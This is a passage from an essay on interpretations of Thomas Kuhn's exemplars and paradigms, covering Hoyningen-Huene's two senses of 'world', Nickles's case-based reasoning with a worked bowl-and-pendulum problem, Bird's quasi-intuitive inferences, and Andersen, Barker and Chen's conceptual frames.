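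So Kuhn can grant Turner that habits differ from person to person. Habits that have always led to the same answers may still lead to different ones in a new case, and Hoyningen-Huene gives an example from about 3,500 years ago. The ancient Egyptians could tell south by the sky, by the Nile, which flows north, or by passing ships, which set sail to go upstream. At home the three signs always agreed. Then an expedition reached the Euphrates, which flows the other way. An inscription of King Thutmose I calls it "that inverted water which goes downstream in going upstream". The Egyptians had built a fact about the Nile into their words for directions, and where that fact didn't hold, the result sounded like nonsense rather than a false belief, though the paradox may also have been partly deliberate. Two Egyptians who told south by different signs could have agreed all their lives and first disagreed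 at the Euphrates.

### Regrouping the planets and the metals

In the Postscript, Kuhn says that every revolution changes some similarity relations, so that things people had put together end up in different groups, and the reverse. His first example is the sun, the moon, Mars and the earth before and after Copernicus. Hoyningen-Huene gives a fuller version, which he credits to the historian Peter Barker:

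| Body | Aristotelian tradition | Galileo and Descartes |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Mars | planet | planet |
| Earth | in a class by itself | planet |

Only Mars keeps its old label, and the group it belongs to has changed. The word "planet" survived because most of the things it named were still grouped together.

Kuhn's chemical example is the transfer of metals from compounds to elements. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought a metal consisted of phlogiston and a calx, the powder left after strong heating drove the phlogiston off. Lavoisier held that heating adds oxygen, so the calx is the compound and the metal is the simpler substance. Chemists who accepted this could no longer say metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston. Kuhn adds that the transfer was essential to new theories of combustion, acidity and chemical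 combination, and that the changes soon spread through all of chemistry.

Chemists could not simply add the new grouping to the old one. Kuhn later explained why with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no-overlap" principle, under which two kinds in a taxonomy may share members only if one lies wholly inside the other. Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn counted as planets both before and after Copernicus. But the old kind also included the sun and the moon, and the Copernican kind also included the earth. Neither kind contains the other, so no single taxonomy can include both.

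One might object that the last few sentences described both kinds in the same language. Kuhn answered that a historian who can do this has learned a second language, which is different from translating it into the first. His answer is reasonable, but it makes incommensurability much less alarming than it sounded in 1962. A reader can learn the older scheme of planets in a minute or two, although learning to do astronomy with it would take far longer.

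### Two senses of "world"

In *Structure*, Kuhn seems to contradict himself in a single sentence, writing that the world does not change with a change of paradigm but that "the scientist afterward works in a different world". The philosopher Israel Scheffler accused him of extravagant idealism, and Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that Kuhn should have left the chapter containing the sentence in a taxi.

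Hoyningen-Huene (2022), in *Is Kuhn's "World Change Through Revolutions" Comprehensible?*, reads Kuhn as using "world" in two senses. The world in itself stays the same through a revolution, while the phenomenal world changes. To distinguish them, Hoyningen-Huene calls the parts of reality that originate with the people who study it "subject-sided" and the parts that are independent of those people "object-sided". We ordinarily count only what is object-sided as real. On the Kantian view he finds in Kuhn, everything we are justified in calling real has both object-sided and subject-sided parts.

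Applied to the table, this means that nobody invented the sun or chose how hot it is, but whether it belongs with the stars rather than with the moon depends partly on similarity relations that astronomers acquire. A student acquires them too by working through Copernican problems, and so enters the world in which her teachers work. Neither she nor her teachers have access to the world in itself. Kant thought the general form of experience was fixed for everyone, but for Kuhn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a new paradigm can change it.

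It is hard to say anything about the world in itself without undermining its distinction from the phenomenal world. In 1969 Kuhn gave its role to stimuli. Two groups can receive the same stimuli but have different sensations, and so, he said, in some sense live in different worlds. But stimuli seem to belong to a phenomenal world too, since physicists describe them, for example as light of a given wavelength, and a later physics might describe them differently. Ten years later, Kuhn called the view he was groping towards Kantian "but without 'things in themselves'", and did not say what would take over the role of stimuli. Hoyningen-Huene recalls that Friedrich Jacobi raised a similar problem for Kant in 1787, complaining that he needed the thing in itself to enter Kant's system but could not stay in the system with it. According to Hoyningen-Huene, Kuhn was completely unaware of the problem,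 at least in the 1960s and 1970s.

Some readers, including Bird, take Kuhn's talk of changing worlds to be a metaphor or a matter of psychology. Kuhn once thought it a metaphor he could do without, but by 1984, in his Thalheimer Lectures at Johns Hopkins University, he said he saw no alternative to taking it literally.

### Whether anyone needs the changing worlds

Most scientists would say that only their predecessors' view of the world changed, not the world itself. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, for example, but it never existed. Hoyningen-Huene admits that nearly everyone finds this convincing, and offers two reasons why Kuhn wanted to go further.

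People hold a worldview with less conviction than a settled fact. A person who speaks of her worldview allows that there are others and that hers may be false, but it would be odd to say "in my worldview, dinosaurs once existed". Copernicus's arrangement of the planets began as a hypothesis, but later astronomers treated it as the world they were studying. Many scientists treat their paradigm's description of the world as fact in this way, though Hoyningen-Huene notes exceptions. Niels Bohr and Stephen Hawking denied that physical theories reveal what nature is like, yet nobody could have told from their scientific practice that they were not realists. A physicist can therefore solve a paradigm's puzzles without accepting its description of the world as fact.

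Kuhn's other reason came from his work as a historian. He belonged to a school that tried to describe past science only in terms its practitioners could have used. Hoyningen-Huene applies this rule to an imagined case. Most cosmologists accepted dark matter in 2022, but in his example they have all abandoned it by 2042 for a modified law of gravity. In 2022 they say that the universe contains dark matter, and in 2042 they say that it contains none. Both statements are about the universe. If a historian rewrites the first to report only what cosmologists believed, she seems to be correcting it in light of later science, which her school forbids. If she leaves both as they are, she may be tempted to say that the universe changed.

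Hoyningen-Huene concludes that she should resist. She can write that almost all cosmologists took dark matter as fact in 2022 and that almost all took its absence as fact in 2042. This is faithful to both groups and commits her to no metaphysics. He recommends entering a philosophical dispute only when necessary, a rule he calls "HH's razor".

The razor defeats the historian's argument for changing worlds, but the Kantian thesis could still be true. Hoyningen-Huene calls it a serious candidate because philosophers have not settled whether successful theories describe what exists. Larry Laudan argued for doubt in 1981 by listing theories that were once very successful but assumed entities that turned out not to exist. But the list is awkward evidence for Kuhn. Putting phlogiston on it means saying that phlogiston never existed, even when the best chemists took it for granted, which is what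 someone who believes in one unchanging world would say. The list therefore gives us much more reason to doubt today's theories than to think that what exists depends partly on us.

Ian Hacking suggested a more modest version, in which individual things stay as they were but scientists work in a world of new kinds. This fits the planets well, since the sun, the moon, Mars and the earth all existed before and after Copernicus. It fits phlogiston less well, because phlogiston never existed and so there was nothing to regroup. Hoyningen-Huene's account of learning holds on any of these views, since a student learns to group the earth with Mars whether or not doing so helps to make up a world.

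### From the matrix to the lexicon

In Hoyningen-Huene's account, exemplary solutions guide normal science because scientists recognise new problems and judge new solutions by analogy with problems already solved. Kuhn soon stretched the word "paradigm" from these solutions to everything a group shares. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, quotes Kuhn's recollection that he arrived at the concept only a few months before a lecture in June 1959, and that by 1961 and 1962 it had "expanded to global proportions".

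Kindi, citing Hoyningen-Huene's book, reports that Kuhn dropped the term "disciplinary matrix" in his later writings. In a 1990 letter, Kuhn said he had often wished he had thought of "research programme", a phrase the philosopher Imre Lakatos made famous, for the wide sense of "paradigm".

Kuhn wrote instead about lexicons. A lexicon is a community's network of terms for kinds of things, and its structure consists of the similarity and dissimilarity relations among those things. Hoyningen-Huene gives two reasons for the change. Kuhn's research on perception had led him to try inverting matrices of about 50 by 50, which was laborious in 1969. He also came to think he had been wrong to compare revolutions to the moment when a drawing of a duck starts to look like a rabbit. Only individuals have that experience, whereas a revolution happens to a group, and language belongs to a group in a way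 that perception does not.

Kuhn died before finishing the book that was to complete the new account, and the drafts appeared in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). According to Bojana Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction*, he planned nine chapters in three parts, finished drafts of five, left the sixth incomplete and made only sparse notes for the last three. In the second part, "A World of Kinds", he turns to research on how children acquire concepts, which he wanted as a basis for his theory of meaning. The third part was to find room for "a robust notion of the world that science investigates", and an appendix was to compare the book with *Structure*. The drafts confirm his move to kinds and lexical structures, but because he wrote neither the third part nor the appendix, they do not settle how literally he finally meant his talk of changing worlds.

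The lexicon covers some of what the disciplinary matrix covered. People can build beliefs about nature into the way they use words, as the Egyptian example shows. Kuhn had said something similar of formulas that are partly definitions. But the lexicon is a list of kinds and has no obvious place for values, since two physicists can classify everything alike and still disagree about whether accuracy matters more than consistency.

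### Kindi's defence of the wide sense

Kindi thinks Kuhn should not have apologised for the wide sense of "paradigm". In his last interview, Kuhn said that the word had been perfectly good until he stretched it from models to "the whole bloody tradition". But he had preferred to compare paradigms with legal precedents rather than with a Latin textbook's *amo, amas, amat*, which another regular verb of the same type could replace. Later judges extend a precedent to new cases, and it remains in force beside them. Kindi argues that Kuhn chose this comparison because precedents build a tradition, so it is odd that he then objected to using "paradigm" for the tradition.

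She also finds Kuhn inconsistent in the same interview. He recalls that paradigms solved his problem because they let him account for all sorts of agreement among scientists, yet he complains of having used the word for more than one sort. She also asks why, if the wide sense was a mistake, he gave it a new name in 1969 instead of dropping it.

Kindi's own account starts from Wittgenstein. Suppose a teacher shows a child a piece of blue cloth and says "blue". The child can't tell from the cloth alone whether the word refers to its colour, texture or shape. She learns this through training, and once she can apply the word correctly to new things, she is following a rule that nobody has had to state. When many people follow such rules together, they have a practice, and in time a tradition. Kindi concludes that exemplars set rules rather than replacing them. Scientists do without the abstract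 rules that philosophers used to prescribe, such as "confirm your hypotheses", but not without the rules that exemplars set.

This usefully corrects the slogan that exemplars replace rules. It fits the mechanics student, who follows a rule when she adds up the forces but needs examples to learn what counts as a force. But Kuhn had a good reason to keep the two senses of "paradigm" apart. He used exemplars to explain why scientists agree about so much else, and that explanation becomes circular if "paradigm" also means everything they agree about. Separating the senses also removes most of the inconsistency, since a shared model can explain many kinds of agreement even if its name shouldn't cover them all. It also explains why Kuhn still needed a word for everything scientists agree about.

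Kindi also holds that Kuhn was clarifying how our concepts of rule, example and practice fit together, not proposing a psychology of learning. She treats his early psychological work as an experiment that he gave up. The drafts in *Last Writings*, published after her chapter, make this harder to maintain because Kuhn returns to psychology in them.

Her claim that Kuhn's later terms concern language and leave out the practical side of paradigms seems stronger. A lexicon cannot easily record how Huygens treated a swinging rod as a collection of separate points, though it can record that the earth is a planet. Hoyningen-Huene could reply that seeing one motion as like another is also a kind of grouping, and the Postscript lists free fall, the pendulum and planetary motion among the things Galileo's work regrouped. Even so, a student who knows which solved problem hers resembles still has to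 write down the equation for her own.

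## Nickles's reading: reasoning from cases and models

Thomas Nickles, a philosopher at the University of Nevada, Reno, found Kuhn's account suggestive but sketchy, and extended it using computer programs that turn old solutions into new ones in steps anyone can inspect. In *Normal Science: From Logic to Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning* (2003), he treats Kuhn's exemplars as a stock of cases, and normal science largely as the work of adapting them.

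Nickles contrasts this with two other pictures of science. In one, scientists apply a method whose rules work in any field. In the other, which he associates with Popper, science advances through flashes of genius that nobody can explain. Kuhn thought that most research is routine but that scientists have few rules for doing it. In Nickles's words, Kuhn made science "far more routinized yet far less methodical" than his opponents had imagined. Research can be routine without many rules if scientists copy good examples.

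Nickles thinks exemplars also help with an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. If someone knows the answer to a question, she doesn't need to look for it, and if she doesn't know it, she won't recognise it when she finds it. Kuhn's scientist is somewhere in between. An astronomer who has just discovered a comet doesn't know its orbit, but she knows from earlier comets that the answer will be a few numbers describing a curve round the sun, and how to calculate them from a series of sightings. The drawback is that scientists may fail to recognise work that resembles no known solution. Nickles asks whether Aristotle would have known what to do with a textbook on quantum mechanics, and admits that revolutions are a serious difficulty for Kuhn on this reading.

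### From rules to cases

Nickles's main evidence against rules comes from the history of artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, wrote the General Problem Solver, which used logic and rules of thumb meant for any subject but worked only on sharply defined problems. From the late 1960s, other researchers asked specialists what rules they used and programmed those. Some specialists struggled to supply any, while others gave rules that looked like afterthoughts or contradicted what they had said about a different problem. The programs also slowed down as they acquired more knowledge, whereas human experts often speed up. Textbook writers had long been collecting worked examples without much trouble.

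This is roughly what Kuhn would have predicted, though a specialist who can't state her rules may still be following some. Some programmed rules did work. MYCIN, a program written at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind comparison, outside specialists rated its advice on meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford physicians.

In the 1980s and 1990s, some researchers turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one in its library and adapting the solution. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave what became the standard description in 1994:

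1. **Retrieve** the most similar stored case.
2. **Reuse** its solution, changing whatever the new problem requires.
3. **Revise** the result if it fails a test.
4. **Retain** the new problem and its solution for later use.

### A block in a bowl

In an invented mechanics problem, a small block slides without friction inside a hemispherical bowl with a radius R of 1 metre. It starts from rest where the line from the block to the sphere's centre makes an angle of 60 degrees with the vertical. How long does it take to reach the bottom?

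The library contains three solved problems:

- **Ramp:** a block slides from rest down a smooth, straight ramp of length L and slope θ. It takes √(2L/(g sin θ)).
- **Pendulum:** a bob on a string of length l makes a small swing. It takes a quarter of a period, (π/2)√(l/g), to go from its highest point to its lowest.
- **Spring:** a weight of mass m bobs on a hanging spring of stiffness k. It takes (π/2)√(m/k) to go from its lowest point to the middle.

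The program compares the new problem with each case on four features. It scores each feature 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results.

| Feature of the new problem | Ramp | Pendulum | Spring | Surface weights | Structural weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moving body is a block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| It touches a smooth surface | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
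| Its path is part of a circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The force along the path grows with distance from the resting point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The surface weights favour how the problem looks, which is what beginners in physics tend to focus on. With these weights, the ramp scores 0.8, the pendulum 0.2 and the spring 0.1, so the program retrieves the ramp. To reuse the ramp's solution, it replaces the curve with a straight line from the starting point to the bottom. The line is 1 metre long and slopes at 30 degrees, which gives a time of 0.64 seconds.

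With the structural weights, the pendulum scores 0.9, the spring 0.6 and the ramp 0.1. The program can reuse the pendulum's solution by putting R in place of l, which gives an answer of 0.50 seconds. The substitution works because the bowl pushes on the block at right angles to its path, just as the string pulls on the bob, so neither force changes the speed.

The true time is 0.54 seconds, so both answers need revising. The pendulum formula holds only for small swings, but multiplying its result by 1 + α²/16, where α is the starting angle in radians, gives a good approximation for larger ones. At 60 degrees this adds 7 per cent and gives 0.54. The ramp's answer is harder to repair because it treats a changing force as constant. Replacing the single ramp with many short ones could fix this, but that amounts to solving the problem again. The program then retains the bowl problem, along with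 the correction for large swings.

The ramp was the right case for Kuhn's student because the student wanted the force at a single point, so the weights have to depend on the question.

### Whether the score is a rule

Kuhn wanted exemplars to replace rules, but a weighted score is a rule. It specifies the respects in which cases count as similar, whereas Kuhn refused the question "similar with respect to what?" Nickles anticipates the objection that case-based reasoning programs only hide their rules in the procedures for storing and finding cases. He reports that supporters accept this to some degree but insist that the cases come first.

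The bowl suggests that they are right. The weights solve nothing without the library. They also don't define a pendulum or tie the symbol f to a measurement, so they are not the correspondence rules that Kuhn was attacking. But two other parts of the procedure cause more trouble for him. First, to fill in the last row of the table, somebody had to notice how the force on the block changes along its path, which is most of what the stuck student can't do. The score compares descriptions that someone has already made, so it doesn't explain Kuhn's learned similarity. Second, replacing l with R relied on a general fact about forces at right angles to a path. Nickles says that the main problem for case-based reasoning is adapting old cases to new ones, and that nobody understands how people do it either.

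He adds in Kuhn's defence that knowing the laws of mechanics would probably not have helped the baseball player Willie Mays catch a ball. This seems right about catching but is less convincing about physics, where people do write down the laws and argue from them.

### Models that no case contains

Nancy Nersessian, a cognitive scientist and historian of physics, wrote the next chapter of the same volume, on conceptual change. She thinks stored cases are often too specific, because a solution transfers only when the new problem is very close to the old one. In the model-based reasoning she describes, scientists build a model of the situation, work out how it would behave, and change it until it fits what they know. The model may combine features from several sources, and it is easier to adapt than a case because it leaves more unspecified.

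One of her examples is the model that James Clerk Maxwell used in 1861 and 1862 to develop his theory of electromagnetism. He wanted a mechanism that behaved like Michael Faraday's magnetic lines of force, which seem to pull along their length and push one another apart. A spinning column of fluid tends to shorten and bulge outwards in the same way, so he imagined space full of tiny vortices. But where two neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, their surfaces move in opposite directions and would rub. Engineers avoid this problem by placing an idle wheel between two gears, so Maxwell put small rolling particles between his vortices and treated their flow as an electric current. When he made the vortices elastic, he found that the medium could carry waves at about the speed of light.

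No earlier solution contained this arrangement, and Nersessian says Maxwell meant it as an imaginary system. She thinks it mattered because it captured relations that many different mechanisms could share. Newton had reasoned similarly when he ignored the differences between a planet and a projectile and kept what their motions had in common.

Reasoning from cases differs from reasoning from models partly in degree. Huygens started from Galileo's point pendulum, which looks like retrieving a stored case, but he also imagined the bonds inside a swinging body vanishing in mid-swing, which no stored case contained. Nickles sees no conflict between the two approaches, provided the cases are a kind of model. Even so, Maxwell's steps took a kind of deliberate work that Kuhn leaves out when he talks of "seeing as".

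She also disputes Kuhn's confidence in textbook problems. Many studies have found that after a physics course, large numbers of students can do the calculations but still believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, whereas in Newton's theory only a change of motion needs a force. Nersessian gives much of the credit for producing physicists to the apprenticeship that follows, usually in graduate school, where students see how researchers adapt what they know. These findings limit Kuhn's claim that students learn what a law means by doing problems, since a student can apparently learn to choose the right equation and still misunderstand the word "force".

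### Failures and changing exemplars

Nickles thinks Kuhn's account has several gaps, and comparing it with computer programs makes some of them easier to see. The scientific exemplars in Kuhn's early work are all or nearly all successes. Janet Kolodner's textbook *Case-Based Reasoning* (1993) recommends storing failures as well, so that a program can avoid repeating them. In the bowl example, it would be useful to keep the answer of 0.64 seconds with a warning not to use the ramp for times on a curve.

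Physics textbooks do include some failures. They explain that classical physics predicts a hot body should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies, and students learn from this where classical methods stop working. Kuhn could easily have counted such examples as exemplars. Johnny already learns from failures at the zoo, since wrongly calling a bird a swan helps him learn which birds aren't swans. So this seems to be an omission in Kuhn's choice of examples rather than a flaw in the idea.

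Nickles also doubts that students and researchers use the same exemplars, as Kuhn's account requires. A student may rely on the block-on-a-ramp problem, but an experienced physicist can reconstruct it whenever she needs it and so has little reason to store it. Studies of memory suggest that people reconstruct the past more than they replay it. Nickles concludes that human thinking is probably not much like present-day case-based programs. Perhaps the problems train the student's sense of likeness and then drop out of use. Researchers at the frontier draw on recent technical papers, or on almost anything. The immunologist Niels Jerne, for example, modelled the immune system on the puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, proposing that the body can recognise a substance it has never encountered because it already has antibodies that fit it.

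If every solution adapts an earlier one, it is unclear where the first cases came from. Kuhn's usual strategy was to look for a tradition that the historian had missed. In the 1820s, Sadi Carnot worked out the ideal cycle of a heat engine and an early form of the second law of thermodynamics. Kuhn showed that these results, which seem to come from nowhere when compared with the heat theory of the time, make sense as the work of an engineer. This explains Carnot's results, but not where the engineers got their own first cases. Nickles thinks new traditions can form when old ones divide or cross, and says this needs much more study.

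Nickles's most important criticism is that Kuhn treats exemplars as permanent, although scientists change them by using them. If a problem doesn't quite fit an exemplar, scientists can adjust the problem or reinterpret the exemplar. His best example comes from Kuhn's own later history of quantum theory. In 1900, Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from a hot body, and according to Kuhn he was still working within classical physics. Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were interested in a different problem and read far more radical ideas into Planck's work. Over the next two decades, physicists derived the formula in new ways. In 1924, Satyendra Nath Bose based it on a new method of counting particles, which Einstein extended to gases. The same formula was now an example of a different approach from Planck's.

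Mechanics has a similar history. In the *Principia*, Newton stated his second law in words, as a proportion between force and change of motion, and treated planetary orbits mainly by geometry. Leonhard Euler and others later turned the law into the equations that students now use, so a textbook's "Newtonian" solution for an orbit is not Newton's own. A historian who says that one exemplar guided physicists for two centuries needs to say which version they learned and when.

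This makes normal science less rigid than Kuhn suggested, and revolutions less abrupt. Many small changes in what scientists take a solution to show can look like a revolution to someone who sees only the beginning and the end. But it also makes it harder to say when two people share an exemplar, and Kuhn needs to be able to say this if exemplars are to explain why they agree. Nickles returned to the subject in a 2012 chapter, "Some Puzzles about Kuhn's Exemplars".

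### Cases in law and medicine

Supporters of case-based reasoning often compare it to the use of precedents in law. John Forrester, a historian of science who had studied with Kuhn at Princeton, argues in *On Kuhn's Case* (2007) that what Kuhn said about the natural sciences applies even more obviously to law, medicine and psychoanalysis. Lawyers and doctors reason from one case to another, often without any grand theory.

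He also suggests where Kuhn may have come across the idea. Harvard's law school had taught through cases since the late nineteenth century, and its medical and business schools adopted the method later. James Conant, Harvard's president, then used historical cases to teach science to students who would not become scientists, and recruited Kuhn to help. In his 1957 book on Copernicus, Kuhn wrote that the technical facts such students learn serve mainly "as paradigms". On Forrester's account, Kuhn took a new step a few years later when he claimed that scientists themselves work from shared examples.

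Forrester illustrates legal reasoning with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 United States Supreme Court decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The Hippocratic Oath, which forbids doctors to perform abortions, seemed to count against this right. Justice Harry Blackmun cited a historian who had traced the prohibition to the followers of Pythagoras, a small minority of Greeks. By reclassifying the oath as a local code rather than a universal standard of medical conduct, Blackmun changed what it was similar to, much as Copernicus did with the earth.

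If Forrester is right, exemplars can't be what distinguishes science from other kinds of expert work. That makes it harder to use them to explain why physics advances as it does, but it doesn't undermine the claim that physicists use them. One difference may be in the third step of the cycle. Physicists can use a stopwatch to find that 0.64 seconds is wrong, whatever they would prefer, whereas a legal precedent stands until a court or legislature changes it. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 without any comparable measurement.

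### What the programs can show about scientists

A working case-based program shows that some problems can be solved by adapting old solutions, without deriving each answer from general principles. This is a serious challenge to critics who thought that reasoning without explicit rules must be irrational. It doesn't follow that scientists reason this way, since machines and people can get the same result by different means. MYCIN's success with several hundred rules, for example, doesn't show that doctors follow those rules.

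The inference has become weaker since Nickles wrote. He already wondered whether neural networks might make stored cases unnecessary, and large ones now solve textbook problems in mechanics although nobody gave them a list of rules or an indexed library of cases. At least three kinds of program can therefore do some of what experts do, so their success doesn't show which kind a physicist most resembles. Her mistakes might be better evidence, because someone who relies on stored cases should go wrong when a new problem looks like a familiar one but has a different structure, and the wrong answer should show which case she used. Dedre and Donald Gentner found something of this kind in a study that Nersessian cites. Some people pictured electricity as flowing water and others as a moving crowd, and the researchers could trace particular errors about circuits to the picture each person used.

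## Bird's reading: trained cognitive habits and the evidence for them

Whether physicists reason from remembered problems is partly a question for psychology, and Alexander Bird, a British philosopher of science, thinks Kuhn meant it as one. Bird's reading is naturalistic, meaning that he lets scientific findings count for or against philosophical claims. In "Naturalizing Kuhn" (2005) and several later papers, he treats Kuhn's claims about exemplars as hypotheses about how people think.

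Kuhn already had a little evidence of this kind in 1962. *Comprendiendo los paradigmas de Kuhn a la luz de la ciencia cognitiva* (Bird, 2020) describes an experiment that Kuhn cited in *Structure*. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for between a hundredth of a second and a second. A few of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts, and people took on average four times as long to identify these. Some saw a normal card, some saw a purple or grey one, and some lost confidence in what they were seeing. Bird calls this evidence very indirect. It shows that experience shapes what people see, but identifying a card is very different from solving a scientific problem.

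Philosophers in the 1960s mostly thought such evidence was irrelevant. They allowed that psychology might explain how a scientist comes up with an idea, but thought only logic could determine whether the idea was justified. They concluded that if Kuhn needed psychology to explain why scientists accept a theory, he must think science irrational. Kuhn later moved away from psychology, and in 1991 he said that many of his central conclusions could be derived from first principles. Bird regrets this change and prefers Kuhn's 1962 position.

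### Judging a solution by its likeness to an old one

On Bird's reading, Kuhn holds that a scientist judges a proposed solution to a puzzle by comparing the puzzle and solution with an exemplary puzzle and its solution. She accepts the new solution if the two pairs are sufficiently alike, and what counts as sufficiently alike may vary between fields. Bird thinks Kuhn put this account in place of an older view, on which a scientist tests a hypothesis by deducing its predictions and comparing them with the evidence, and the logic is the same in every field.

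Bird's best example is Charles-Augustin Coulomb's work on electricity in the 1780s. Newton had shown that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. This gave physicists the problem of finding the corresponding law for electric force, and also suggested the answer. Franz Aepinus had already proposed an inverse-square law without any experimental evidence. Coulomb then measured the force with a torsion balance, an instrument much like the one John Michell had designed to measure gravity. Other physicists had trouble repeating the experiment, and historians still disagree about whether Coulomb could have got the results he reported. Bird concludes that for Coulomb and many of his contemporaries, the likeness to gravity was itself strong evidence for the law.

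They were right about the law, but the same kind of reasoning can fail. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. When he found an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, he again proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades, and some reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. The Mercury puzzle and Le Verrier's solution closely resembled an exemplar, so likeness can justify taking a solution seriously but can't replace testing it.

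Bird compares the scientist to a connoisseur, someone who can tell who painted a picture she has never seen. The art dealer Bendor Grosvenor says this ability comes from studying a painter's work repeatedly, until the style is as familiar as a friend's handwriting. In 1939 the art historian Max Friedländer described glancing at a picture and declaring it a Memling without further examination. According to Grosvenor, only about half of Friedländer's attributions are still accepted. Bird takes this to show that such judgments improve with careful looking, even if the connoisseur still can't say exactly what her judgment is based on.

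The example also raises a problem for Bird. Friedländer presumably felt as sure of his mistaken attributions as of his correct ones. Historians could correct him because they had other evidence, such as documents, the age of the materials and the judgments of other experts. Bird argues that it would be odd to call such recognition irrational when it is very successful, as when parents recognise their own children. But we need independent evidence that it is successful, and in science that evidence usually comes from experiment.

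### Inferences that become second nature

The main idea in Bird's account is the quasi-intuitive connection, an inference that feels like intuition but is learned. Training has made it second nature, so a person makes it without working through the steps. Bird compares it to a pianist's fingering, which takes conscious thought at first and none later. He thinks the habit replaces the earlier reasoning, so the pianist or physicist no longer goes through those steps, even unconsciously.

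Bird illustrates this with a physics question in his chapter of *Rethinking Scientific Change and Theory Comparison* (Soler, Sankey and Hoyningen-Huene, 2008). A thin rectangular plate hangs from a hinge along one edge in a stream of fluid that exerts a pressure in the direction of flow. How does the angle θ between the plate and the stream change over time, if θ is small? Many physicists would see at once that the plate is like a pendulum turned on its side, with the stream in place of gravity. They could then write down

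θ = θ_max sin(kt)

where θ_max is the largest angle, t is time and k is a constant. This is simple harmonic motion, in which a small swing takes as long as a large one.

The answer is correct if the stream pushes on the plate equally hard at every angle, as gravity does on a pendulum. But a plate nearly edge-on to a stream presents very little area to it, and if the force is proportional to that area, it varies with sin θ. The force's leverage about the hinge also varies with sin θ, so for small angles the turning effect varies with θ² instead of θ. The motion is then no longer simple harmonic, and a swing half as large takes about 1.4 times as long. Bird doesn't specify either assumption in his question. A physicist who instantly sees the plate as a pendulum may never notice that she has assumed a constant force, so the example shows that a quasi-intuitive connection can be dangerous as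 well as useful.

Bird uses these connections to explain what Kuhn meant by saying that scientists work in different worlds. An Aristotelian who sees a puck sliding across ice infers that something is causing it to move. A Newtonian looks for a cause only if the puck speeds up, slows down or turns. Neither needs to consult a theory first. In 2005 Bird identified a scientist's world with the connections that her community shares. He later widened it to the whole disciplinary matrix, and emphasised how hard its elements are to change. On this account, "world" means not much more than it does in "the world of a poet" or "the world of a footballer". Hoyningen-Huene, whose own account of the phenomenal world is closer to Kant, writes in his *Commentary on Bird's Paper* that Bird's was the first fully worked-out alternative to it.

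Incommensurability then becomes a failure to follow someone else's inferences. Bird's everyday example is a recipe with the instruction to break two eggs into a bowl. The writer doesn't add that the shells should be left out, because every cook knows that. Scientific papers leave out far more, and a reader without the writer's training will find gaps that the writer didn't notice. Bird conjectures that this is why Kuhn first thought Aristotle an incomprehensibly bad physicist and later admired him.

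On this view, incommensurability is often one-sided. Galileo had learned the old physics and understood his opponents, but many of them did not understand him. They took it for granted that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and more evidence alone might not dislodge such an ingrained assumption. Bird suggests that thought experiments help by making a hidden contradiction explicit. In Galileo's, a light stone is tied to a heavy one. On that assumption, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together are heavier than either, so they should also fall faster than the heavy one alone.

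Some physics students accept Newton's laws but still think that motion needs a force, which is some evidence that habits of this sort are distinct from beliefs. In a study reported in 1982, John Clement asked engineering students which forces act on a tossed coin while it is rising. Most drew an upward force as well as gravity, including many who had taken a mechanics course. According to Bird, these dispositions change by the time students reach graduate school. This fits his account well, though a student who only half understood Newton's laws might make the same mistake.

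Bird admits that his evidence about incommensurability among working scientists is largely anecdotal.

### Concepts as frames

Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen also used psychology to explain Kuhn, but they started from research on concepts. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) relies on Eleanor Rosch's discovery in the 1970s that people reliably rate some examples of a concept as better than others. They think a sparrow is a more typical bird than a chicken, for instance. Rosch found the same effect for tools, clothing and furniture, and other researchers found it for facial expressions and even numbers. If a concept were a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, everything that met them would be an equally good example.

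Andersen and colleagues use the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's "dynamic frames" to describe how such concepts are built. A frame consists of attributes, the values each can take, and constraints on which values go together. Their frame for a celestial body around 1700 has five attributes, four with three possible values and one with two. This allows 162 combinations, but astronomers of the time recognised only five kinds of body: stars, planets, satellites, comets that return and comets that don't.

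Their simplest example of a revolution concerns birds. In this frame a beak is either round or pointed and a foot is either webbed or clawed, which gives four combinations. Naturalists had found that round beaks go with webbed feet and pointed beaks with claws, so they recognised only two kinds of bird. Then they met the screamer, a South American bird:

| | Beak | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | round | webbed |
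| Land bird | pointed | clawed |
| Screamer | pointed | webbed |

The screamer has the beak of a land bird and the feet of a water bird. It can't be both, because two kinds in one taxonomy may not partly overlap, and naturalists can't leave it out, because every bird has to belong to one kind or the other. They could deal with the anomaly only by rebuilding the frame. They added attributes that had not mattered before, including the plumage and the tarsus (part of the lower leg), and replaced the two kinds with three, called Natatores, Grallatores and Gallinae. This separated some birds that had been grouped together. According to Andersen and colleagues, a revolution is a change of this sort, in which scientists regroup things in ways that their old taxonomy ruled out.

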